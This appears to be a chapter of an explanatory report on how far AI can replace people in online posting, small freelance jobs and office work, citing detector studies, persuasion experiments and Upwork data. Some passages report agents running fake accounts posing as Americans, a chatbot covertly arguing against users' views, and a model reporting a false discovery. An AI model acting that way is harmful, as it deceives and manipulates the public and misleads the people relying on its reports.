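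## Whether online posting still needs a person

The bakery's weekly posts look like good work for an agent on its own, because they are short and the owner can delete a bad one in seconds. But a post also needs readers, and an accurate, well-written post can still fail because nobody wants to read it. What a person adds depends on what the post is for:

| Kind of post | What a person contributes | Whether readers are likely to care who wrote it |
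|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions and search-engine articles | Facts, such as ingredients and prices | Hardly, if the facts are right |
| Company social media | News, and a sense of how the company should sound | Somewhat, especially if it sounds like every other company |
| Comments and replies | A reaction or first-hand experience | Often, because they think they are talking to somebody |
| Personal or argumentative writing | The experience or idea itself | Usually, and it may be why they read it |

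An agent with the bakery's price list can describe a rye loaf, but it can't truthfully comment on another shop's page that it enjoyed the croissants.

### How much AI already writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the best current estimate of how common AI text is on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. From a sample of 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, they estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

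AI text is more common on .com pages (29.5%) than on .gov pages (5.8%), and more common on sites that few others link to (27.5%) than on the most-linked sites (11.6%). The little-linked sites include many small businesses, such as a German hair salon and a pizza restaurant. Pages like these mostly state facts, so readers may not mind that AI wrote them. But small businesses also have less money for writers, which would explain the pattern just as well.

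In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a lower figure using the same archive: 10% of English-language pages showed signs of AI in July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the figure was over a third. The Pew Research Center, which ran the study, says only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the larger figure is based on a small part of the sample.

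Both studies used Open Pangram, a detector that its makers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Visokay and colleagues also used Binoculars, which needs no such examples and instead measures how predictable a text is to language models. Detectors of either kind miss some AI text and flag some human text, so

share flagged = (AI share × share of AI text caught) + (human share × share of human text wrongly flagged).

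In one test, Open Pangram caught about 72% of English text that was entirely AI-written. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, when AI had written almost none of them. With those error rates:

| True share of AI pages | Share the detector flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 11.3% |
| 30% | 24.8% |

The raw count is too high when AI text is rare and too low when it is common. Visokay and colleagues corrected for both errors. Bestvater and colleagues reported the raw count and seem to have used a stricter setting, since they flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021. A stricter setting misses more AI text, so their 10% is probably too low.

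AI detectors make more errors on some kinds of text than others. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in languages other than English, and it wrongly flagged 28.5% of older bilingual pages. Researchers can correct for these errors in an average over millions of pages, but the correction can't show whether a particular writer used AI. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it, though the author denies using AI.

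For social media, the main figures come from Pangram, the company behind the detector. Its browser extension scanned about a million posts that users saw between April and June 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share that was entirely AI-generated:

| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Longer posts |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
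| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from alarming figures. But its chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the true shares of AI writing are probably higher, because people who install a detector tend to avoid it (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*).

People still seem to write most replies themselves. Pangram classed 98% of Reddit replies as human. But short replies are hard to judge, and *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that its main detector did not reliably catch machine-written comments. According to PPC Land, Pangram's data leaves out anything under 50 words, which would exclude most of the bakery's captions.

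### Requested posts and unattended accounts

None of these figures shows how many posts were published without a person's involvement, because an owner who requests a caption, reads it and publishes it may post the same words as an agent working alone. Even covert propaganda often has a person directing it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people, probably in China, who repeatedly prompted ChatGPT for posts opposing American data centres.

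Some social media accounts mostly run themselves. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, describes campaigns in which hundreds of agents created accounts, published posts and coordinated across Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. Iran's accounts posed as ordinary Americans. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts that interacted with posts about Israel's elections. Its co-founder called this a safety experiment. Meta says it removed most of the accounts.

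These campaigns show that agents can keep accounts running with little human help, but not that they can attract much of an audience. About 79,400 people followed at least one of the Iran-linked accounts on Instagram, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The accounts invited politicians and news outlets to collaborate, but none accepted. Meta described the engagement as "meaningful but limited".

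Most covert campaigns may not work this way yet. Two Six Technologies, a US defence contractor, found that Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X halved their output between 2024 and 2026. The company thinks the campaigns behind these accounts are using AI to write better posts rather than more posts, and that few campaigns use agents to create accounts.

It can be hard to tell whether an account has an operator, even on a site meant only for agents. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon became famous for posts in which agents founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human involvement in the timing of the posts. Moltbook's agents wake up at regular intervals, while people prompt them whenever they feel like it. Li therefore calculated, for each account,

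irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

Li scored accounts on how irregularly they posted, so an account that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human influence. Li also traced six viral stories, and none had clearly started with an autonomous agent.

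Timing is an imperfect clue because a program can post at random intervals, and regular timing doesn't rule out human influence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Much like the bakery owner's standing instruction, such a file lets a person decide what the account is for without directing each post.

### What readers make of AI posts

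Readers seem to mind AI writing mainly when they know about it. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which people thought less of a message and its sender if they believed AI had helped. Labels disclosing AI content reduced engagement on TikTok. People were also less willing to share news headlines with an AI label, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Yet readers are bad at recognising AI text, and in several experiments they preferred it when they didn't know its source.

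Wu and colleagues then studied LinkedIn, where most readers would have had to guess whether a post was written with AI. They used a detector to score 995,629 posts from 0 to 1 for AI involvement and compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that pattern held from 0 to 1, an entirely AI-written post would get about 16% more than one written without AI.

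AI posts were longer, which accounted for about 60% of the difference, and less often linked to other sites, which accounted for another 34%. Authors might therefore have got most of the benefit by writing longer posts without links themselves. They also chose when to use AI, and may have used it for the posts they cared about most. Reactions are only a rough guide for the bakery, which wants to sell bread.

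Experiments on persuasion come closer to measuring whether writing has its intended effect. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed British policies by text with either an AI or a human, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics and stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

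Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace of about fifty words every minute and a half, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Without that limit, it wrote nearly 300 words per reply and made about three times as many factual claims. A caption is too short for the AI to use that advantage. Still, if a tool can match elite debaters at their own length, a freelancer may not be needed to make fifty words more persuasive.

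In another experiment, AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a professional canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

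Readers are unlikely to catch the AI's mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making things up. If an agent writes that the bakery's sourdough lowers blood pressure, customers may believe it. That is a good reason for someone to check posts that make health claims, even if the agent writes them better than the owner could.

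The participants in those experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot, which for some of them quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

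Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Forty per cent of the people with the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. On the study's broader measure of opinion, the covert chatbot had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. If the covert chatbot affected only the 60 per cent who saw a mention, its effect on them was about 0.057, still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Getting people's attention was a large part of the problem, but it doesn't explain the whole difference.

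Neither experiment involved public posts, but the bakery has a similar problem. An agent can write an excellent argument for rye bread, but most of the town will never see it.

### Blogging as a test of having something to say

Good blog posts may be harder for AI than captions or debates. In 2025 some bloggers pointed out that hardly anyone chose to read blog posts written by AI, even though many people expected it to surpass human experts at nearly everything within a few years. One explanation was that before writing, a blogger has to notice something, such as that customers buy more rye bread when it rains, and realise that it is interesting. Models knew a lot and wrote fluently, but they had no observations of their own to report.

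Others replied that nothing in principle stops an AI from finding things out for itself. Even an agent confined to the internet has plenty to discover. Some readers also said they already enjoy reading a great deal of AI text, in the form of answers to their own questions.

Current models have considerably weakened the argument that online posting still needs a person. Fable 5.2 was finding something new to say when it searched local government agendas for Mollick's planned business. But models are less dependable at judging what they have found. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra reported a false discovery, and a blog post about it would have been new and fluent but wrong.

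What people publish is weak evidence either way. Substack, which hosts many personal newsletters, had the lowest share of AI-generated long posts in Pangram's data. On LinkedIn, 1.6% of posts by the people who used AI most were about politics, compared with 5.9% for those who used it least. People may be writing their own arguments because AI argues badly, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results make that explanation unlikely. They may instead enjoy arguing, or not want to put their name to an opinion that isn't theirs.

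The test also gets harder as models improve. If a chatbot can explain sourdough on request, a blog post that only explains sourdough is no longer worth looking for. So AI could write posts that readers would have admired in 2020 and still fail to attract readers now. A fairer test would mix posts by current models with posts by good bloggers, hide the authors' names, and see which posts people finish.

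### When anyone can publish thousands

Readers' time doesn't grow when posts become cheaper. Suppose 100 local businesses each publish one post a week, and a customer reads 20 of the 100 at random:

| Posts per week | Bakery posts the customer reads each week |
|---|---|
| One from every business | 0.2 |
| Ten from the bakery, one from each of the others | 1.8 |
| Ten from every business | 0.2 |

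Each business has a good reason to publish more, but once they all publish ten times as much, none has gained an advantage. There are signs of this competition on LinkedIn, where authors who increased their use of AI also posted 10.7% more often. Real feeds don't choose posts at random, though, so the bakery might do better with one post that people like than with ten they ignore.

In an extreme case, one Moltbook account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, according to *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026). Research that Li cites found that over 93% of comments on the site got no reply.

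Platforms have responded with rules and filters. Fortune (2026) reports that LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day and that in July it added a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop". About a million people had used the button by late August, according to a later Fortune article (2026). That is under one in a thousand of LinkedIn's registered users, though many of them rarely visit. LinkedIn had promoted AI writing for years and only recently removed its writing assistant from the post button. Reddit deletes AI-generated posts and bans spam accounts, and most of its moderators are hostile to AI.

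LinkedIn still accepts people using AI to refine their own thoughts, and mainly objects to automatic posting and generic content. Rules like these give an owner a reason to stay involved even when the agent writes better than they do, because an account that looks unattended could lose its audience or be removed. The rules matter less for the five captions a week on the bakery's own page, because those don't look much like spam.

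Distrust also hurts people who don't use AI. On a Reddit forum where members guess whether pictures and other media are real, the odds of members mistaking real media for AI rose by about 16% a month, based on the trend in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). AI-detection labels may make this worse. In *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, Watkins describes using Pangram's extension for a week and ending up looking at the labels instead of reading the posts.

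Labelling a post as AI-written may make readers like it less without making it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found AI-written messages any less persuasive when they are labelled.

### Posts with nobody behind them

Some posts need a person to mean them, however well an agent can write. If the bakery's founder died, an agent could write a moving tribute, and customers might not notice that it was AI-written. But they would take it as a sign that the family was grieving and wanted to tell them. If an agent had found the death notice online and published the tribute before anyone at the bakery had thought of posting one, customers would be sending condolences in reply to a message that nobody had meant.

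Reviews have a similar problem. "The best croissant I've had this year" is useful because somebody ate the croissant and compared it with others. An agent could honestly summarise a hundred real reviews, but it can't honestly write its own because it hasn't eaten the croissant.

People also blog to meet others who share their interests, and some readers want to know the author or argue with them. An unattended account might attract interesting replies, but nobody would be there to make friends with the people who wrote them.

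None of this means a person has to operate the tool. The founder's daughter could talk into her phone for two minutes about her father's first oven and leave an agent to turn the recording into a post and publish it. She would be the source of the post without having directed the writing.

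## Whether clients still pay people for small jobs

A business that wants one web page or five captions can buy just that on freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, with a separate price and contract for each job. When an employer gives part of somebody's job to AI, hiring may take years to change, but a client who can get the captions from a tool doesn't post the job. O'Connor (2026), in *الأتمتة تجتاح منصات العمل الحر و«المهام المؤقتة»*, a Financial Times column translated into Arabic, points out that these freelancers have no employer to dismiss them. Instead, they get fewer tasks and earn less, which official statistics may miss.

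Small jobs should disappear from these sites first, even if the tool still needs a lot of direction, because hiring somebody also takes time. Suppose the bakery pays a freelancer $100 for a set of posts, and the owner spends an hour choosing and briefing the freelancer. If the owner's time is worth $60 an hour, the posts cost $160. If the owner could make them with an AI tool in two hours, they would cost $120. An ordering system might cost $5,000 plus five hours of the owner's time, or $5,300 in total. If building it with the tool took the owner 150 hours, it would cost $9,000, so the owner would still hire somebody.

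### Contracts of $500 or less

Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told investors in May 2026 that faster adoption of AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 and below, according to MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Brown said this trend began in late February, when worries about war and instability also began to slow larger contracts. Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, so a $500 limit covers much more than odd jobs.

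Barchart's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that Brown called AI "marginally a net headwind" for the company and expected it to help in the longer term. Upwork also lowered its revenue forecast for the year. Its earlier article, *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, had called substitution by AI "real, but limited and transitional". Upwork earns more when clients spend more, so it has little reason to exaggerate how many jobs AI is taking, but a company with disappointing results may prefer to blame AI and war rather than its own service.

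O'Connor writes that Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, partly blamed updated language models for a slowdown in traffic and demand in the second quarter, and said that AI was automating simple tasks. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Fiverr's active buyers fell by 21.9% in a year, while the number of clients completing projects worth $1,000 or more rose by 13%.

### What counts of job postings show

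Vollna, a data company, counted more than 2.2 million projects posted on Upwork in 2025. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories. Huxiu gives these figures from Vollna's counts:

| Upwork postings | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2025 | −32% |
| IT and networking | 2025 | −27% |
| Translation | 2025 | −20% |
| Entry-level projects | First half of 2026 | −29.3% |
| All projects | First half of 2026 | −19.1% |

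Entry-level projects fell from nearly 15% of postings in 2024 to under 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, their number fell 29%, from 106,485 to 75,268. The whole market was also shrinking, so only about ten percentage points of that fall were specific to entry-level work. AI may also have caused some of the general fall, so those ten points aren't an estimate of its effect.

Clients may still be posting some of the missing entry-level jobs, but labeling them as work for more experienced people. Vollna found that in writing, design and marketing, the typical upper limit on clients' hourly budgets for expert projects fell by about $5 in 2025, so a client who once settled for a beginner may now be able to afford someone better. Clients can also post a job and hire nobody, so the number of postings doesn't measure how many jobs they pay for.

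The categories most exposed to AI didn't always lose the most postings, either. Translation is the most exposed category on Upwork, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), but it lost a smaller share of its postings in 2025 than writing or IT. Perhaps machine translation had already taken many of the easy jobs. Whatever the reason, a raw fall in postings is a poor measure of how much work AI took.

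### Separating AI from everything else

A better method is to compare work that AI can help with to work it can't. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an early study that did this with 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the study found, postings for jobs that seemed easy to automate fell by 21% relative to jobs that depend on manual work.

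Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed Upwork freelancers for much longer. The two UCLA researchers started with 201,857 profiles visible in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 freelancers who listed a field of work and had started at least one contract in 2022. They counted the contracts each freelancer won in every quarter from the start of 2021 to early 2026, about 2.26 million in all. Just over half of these quarterly counts were zero.

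Each field has an AI exposure score, based on the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less without loss of quality. Siddiq and Zhang used a method called difference in differences. In its simplest form,

effect of AI = change in exposed fields − change in unexposed fields.

Invented numbers show why the subtraction matters:

| Contracts per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
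|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 100 | 78 | −22% |
| Photographers | 100 | 85 | −15% |

The estimated loss due to AI is only seven of the 22 contracts, because photographers also lost 15, probably for reasons that affected everybody. Siddiq and Zhang used the same reasoning, but with the full range of exposure scores instead of two groups.

Siddiq and Zhang found that demand in exposed fields fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles. That is much less than the drop in writing postings that Vollna counted, but the two figures don't contradict each other. Vollna measured the total fall in postings over one year, while Siddiq and Zhang measured contracts over several years and excluded changes common to exposed and unexposed fields.

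The 7% could understate or overstate the fall across the whole market. The data leave out freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026, so if AI drove many of them away, the true fall was larger. The data also leave out freelancers who joined after 2022. If clients gave translation jobs to these newcomers, established translators would lose contracts even though clients were still paying people to translate.

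### Less weight on skill, more on price

Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied whom clients choose when they do hire. They trained a model that used each freelancer's profile and hourly rate to predict how many contracts the freelancer would win. They then measured how much each piece of information mattered using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the information used to make it.

After ChatGPT's release, signs of skill such as education, past jobs and client ratings became about 7.8% less important in the fields most exposed to AI, compared with a field that had no exposure. Price became about 1.1% more important. These changes are modest, and a good profile still helps, but they grew to about 10.1% and 1.8% in the final year, according to SmarterArticles. From mid-2025 to early 2026, cheaper freelancers in the most exposed fields won about 7.9% more contracts than expected from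 the earlier trend.

One explanation is that AI tools make freelancers' work more alike. If an inexperienced freelancer with a tool can do nearly as good a job as an expert, clients have less reason to pay for the expert. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization, because clients treat different people's work as interchangeable, as buyers do with grain of the same grade.

Commoditization seems a better explanation than the possibility that profiles have become less informative because anyone can now get AI to write an impressive one. Less informative profiles would explain why freelancers' own descriptions lost about 2.8% of their importance. But credentials lost about 2.4% and reputation about 2.9%, and a chatbot can't easily improve ratings from past clients. Siddiq and Zhang couldn't see clients' job postings or freelancers' proposals, though, which might have shown why clients chose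 as they did.

In either case, these clients were still hiring somebody. The bakery can care less about a freelancer's degree and still want that freelancer to direct the tool. When an operator's skill becomes less valuable, their pay suffers, but that doesn't show that the job can be done without them.

### Larger projects and repair work

A study by OpenAI and Upwork, published on 10 November 2026, gives a more cheerful picture. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that demand shifted between freelance services as AI use grew, and that clients asked for AI in more kinds of work. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the study's figures on prices and hours, which run to April 2026:

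| Measure | AI-related work compared with other work |
|---|---|
| Budget of fixed-price postings | about 52% higher |
| Midpoint of the hourly rate in postings | 1.5% higher |
| Hours in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | about 41% more |

The researchers compared jobs in the same narrow field and month, and left out the most expensive 1% of postings. The figures for hours cover only contracts with recorded work. Since the hourly rates are almost the same, most of the extra budget probably pays for extra work.

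Upwork's earlier article reported that freelancers doing AI-related work earned over 40% more per hour than others. That figure was for earnings, while the new one is for advertised rates, so they aren't strictly comparable. But much of the earlier premium may have come from AI work being concentrated in well-paid fields such as software.

The larger budgets are also weak evidence of what happened to small jobs. Suppose clients post three AI-related jobs worth $100, $300 and $1,000, with an average budget of $467. If the clients with the two smaller jobs start doing them themselves with a tool, only the $1,000 job remains. The average budget more than doubles, although no client is spending more. Comparing jobs within the same field doesn't remove this problem, because small jobs can disappear there too.

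Both publishers benefit from the conclusion that AI leads to bigger projects. OpenAI sells the tools, and Upwork needs larger projects to make up for the small contracts it is losing. That is no reason to reject the figures, but they show only that AI is associated with higher budgets, not that it caused them.

Huxiu reports that Upwork clients started 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production in early 2026 than a year before, while average earnings per contract fell by 13%. At those rates, freelancers' total earnings from these contracts would have risen by about 65%. Newcomers may not get much of this work, since only about 4% of AI-related IT projects were for entry-level freelancers, while nearly 47% were for experts.

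AI has also created some small jobs. Upwork found in August 2026 that job postings for repairing or improving AI output had risen by 70% in a year. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites a larger increase reported by the Guardian, along with complaints from freelancers that clients offer too little for the work. Huxiu gives the example of a client who generates the pictures for a children's book, then hires a professional to correct details, make the style consistent and prepare the files for printing. The client does the first part of the operator's job and pays only for the part they can't do.

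Freelancers who sell harder work can benefit from the same change. Huxiu describes Marcus Grimm, a marketing specialist with more than twenty years of experience, who used AI to go from about four clients to eight. He works as many hours a week as before, because each client now needs five hours instead of ten. Some new clients pay a 20% higher rate, but they still pay 40% less each week than an old client did for ten hours. Even a successful freelancer may therefore be selling less labour to each client. This is one case that Upwork chose to share, and it involves long-term contracts rather than one-off captions.

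### Downturns, fees and other marketplaces

Small businesses may also have bought less because they were short of money. According to Index.vn's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, Upwork's finance chief, Erica Gessert, said customers had mentioned tariffs, energy prices and high interest rates, and that the pressure was greatest on contracts below $500. Brown saw the effect of AI in the same group of contracts, and both executives said the slowdown began in late February, so we can't tell from their statements how much of the fall AI caused.

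Job postings in the wider US economy have also slowed since the recovery from the pandemic. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no sign that AI was even partly responsible, and no fall in postings at firms or in industries that used more AI. They looked at firms' total postings, so they could have missed a fall in a particular occupation, and their data don't include small one-off orders, such as a bakery's order for five captions. Still, their result shows that postings can fall a long way without AI being the cause, which is a good reason to be careful about attributing Vollna's 19.1% to AI.

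A general downturn explains Fiverr's results less well, since its larger projects grew while its number of buyers shrank. It also can't easily explain Siddiq and Zhang's results, because a downturn that hurts translators and photographers equally doesn't affect the comparison between them. A downturn that hurts them unequally could still distort it. For example, high interest rates might lead software companies to cut their spending more than couples cut theirs on wedding photographs. SmarterArticles therefore overstates the method's reach in suggesting that it isolates ChatGPT's effect from everything else in the economy. Still, a one-off slump after the pandemic should have faded by 2026, when the shift from skill to price was strongest.

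Fees might also discourage small jobs. O'Connor writes that freelancers on Upwork have to pay for their proposals with points called Connects, and can pay extra to move a proposal up the list. If a proposal costs $3 and one in ten succeeds, a freelancer spends $30 on average to win a job, which is 30% of a $100 job but only 3% of a $1,000 job. Freelancers might then stop bidding for the smallest jobs or charge more for them, and clients might stop posting them. But these fees apply to every field, so, like a general downturn, they can't by themselves explain why exposed fields lost more contracts.

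Freelancers seem plentiful. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers for its *Future Workforce Index* and found that 38% freelanced, up from 28% a year earlier. More competition among them could push prices down, but it should make small jobs easier to fill.

Finally, clients may be buying the same work somewhere else. Some may be hiring freelancers directly. Fiverr is losing buyers too, so clients aren't simply moving there from Upwork. Upwork is also recruiting bigger customers. Upwork (2026) reports that the number of active clients on its Business Plus plan grew by 35% in the first quarter of 2026, and that 39% of them were new to the company. If Upwork focuses on these businesses, some small clients such as bakeries may leave because the site no longer suits them, whether or not they use AI.

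AI probably accounts for some of the lost small jobs, but fewer than the raw counts suggest. The best evidence is the difference between fields exposed to AI and those that aren't, which appeared soon after ChatGPT's release and was still there in 2026.

### Who does the work that clients no longer post

When a bakery stops posting caption jobs on Upwork, the missing posts don't show whether the owner is directing an AI tool, an agent is working alone, or the bakery has given up on captions. The timing gives some indication, because the 21% fall in easily automated postings had happened by July 2023, before agents were in wide use. If AI caused the fall, people must have been directing it, either clients themselves or freelancers and employees who could now do more work.

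Later evidence also points mainly to people directing the tools. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* classed 61.5% of the ChatGPT use it studied as generic. Nearly half of the rest, or a little under a fifth of the total, involved tasks from outside the user's occupation, which would include a bakery owner writing advertising copy. OpenAI can't tell from this how many of these users would otherwise have hired a freelancer, but they were doing work they might have paid someone else to do.

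When Upwork's small contracts began to decline in February 2026, the best agents were completing fewer than one in twenty projects in the Remote Labor Index. Many of those projects were harder than writing a caption, so some clients may already have been leaving simple work to agents. But clients could also stop hiring by directing the tool themselves. The owner in the earlier example saves $40 on a set of posts this way and spends two hours directing the tool.

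The exposure scores used in Siddiq and Zhang's study have the same limit. They measure how much faster a person could work with AI, so a fall in exposed fields doesn't show that the AI worked alone. Most of the evidence fits the first route, in which the bakery owner stops paying a hired operator and directs the AI instead.

A few contracts may lead to the second route, in which nobody directs the tool. Huxiu describes a $1,000 Upwork job from September 2026 for which the client asked for two years' experience with n8n, a program for linking other software into automatic workflows. A bakery could hire a freelancer with that experience once to set up a system that drafts and publishes its posts every Monday. Upwork's records would show one large AI-related contract and no more orders for captions, whether the system ran unattended or the owner spent every Monday morning rewriting what it produced.

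## Whether lost tasks become lost jobs

Unlike a freelancer who sells only captions, an employee who writes captions on Monday and deals with shop managers the rest of the week will probably keep the job when an agent takes over the captions.

### Why hiring falls first

If AI takes over caption writing that fills a quarter of a marketing assistant's week, a bakery chain with one assistant still needs someone for the other three quarters. A chain with four assistants might manage with three, but it might also keep all four and do more marketing, or hire a fifth if demand is elastic enough.

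Speeding up one task may also just move the work elsewhere. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive at coding, but only part of the gain carried through to the firms' software output or employment. With agents, this was because code review took longer and reviewers sent more of the work back for changes. Such a firm still needs its programmers to review the code.

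When an employer does want fewer people, the easiest way is to stop hiring. Dismissals cost money and damage morale, and the people who leave take useful knowledge with them. In this invented example, a firm has 100 document reviewers, ten of them leave every year, and the firm expects 10% more work next year:

| Extra work each reviewer can do with AI | Reviewers needed | New hires | Dismissals |
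|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 92 | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 85 | 0 | 5 |

A 20% gain cuts the firm's hiring by 90%, but nobody loses a job. The people it would have hired lose out, and many of them are young.

A recession would change the result. If the firm's work fell by 10% instead, it would need 90 reviewers without the tool and could get down to that number through people leaving. With the tool's 20% gain, it would need only 75 and would also have to dismiss 15. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes Goldman Sachs research suggesting that wider job cuts tend not to happen until a recession. A low number of layoffs in a growing economy is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in the next downturn.

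### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers extended the trend from 2005 to 2019, which predicts about 33.4 million jobs, and compared it with the actual number, about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so missing white-collar jobs are ones that the trend predicted but employers never added.

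An estimate like this includes everything that has slowed white-collar hiring since 2019, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic. The hiring boom explains the fall in employment since 2023 better than it explains why employment dropped 4.5% below its old trend. If firms had only hired too many people and then corrected the mistake, employment should have returned to that trend. Higher interest rates could have pushed it below.

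Job postings give slightly more direct evidence of AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, but the share hardly changed across the broader economy.

RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend, mainly on helping workers adapt to AI (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). That gives it a reason to take the threat to jobs seriously. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which have less to gain from a report that blames AI for missing jobs.

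### Young workers in exposed occupations

Comparing occupations over the same period controls for many of the factors that affect all office work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. The August 2026 version follows employment from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

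Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall in exposed jobs is therefore

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%.

A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and across all ages even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people didn't leave or lose those jobs any faster than before.

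The fall in employment was steepest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks rather than to help with them. This distinction comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, which counts many tasks as automated even when a person still directs them. The pattern therefore links the fall to AI use, but not necessarily to AI working without a person directing it.

The main rival explanation is education. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and young graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while holding one or more factors constant:

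| Factor held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for interest rates, which people often blame, makes almost no difference to the gap. Holding education constant halves it, and what remains could be due to chance. But language models may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that degrees teach, in which case holding education constant also removes part of AI's effect. There is a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so education is unlikely to explain all of it.

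There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, but they were roughly back to their earlier positions when ChatGPT came out. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the fall.

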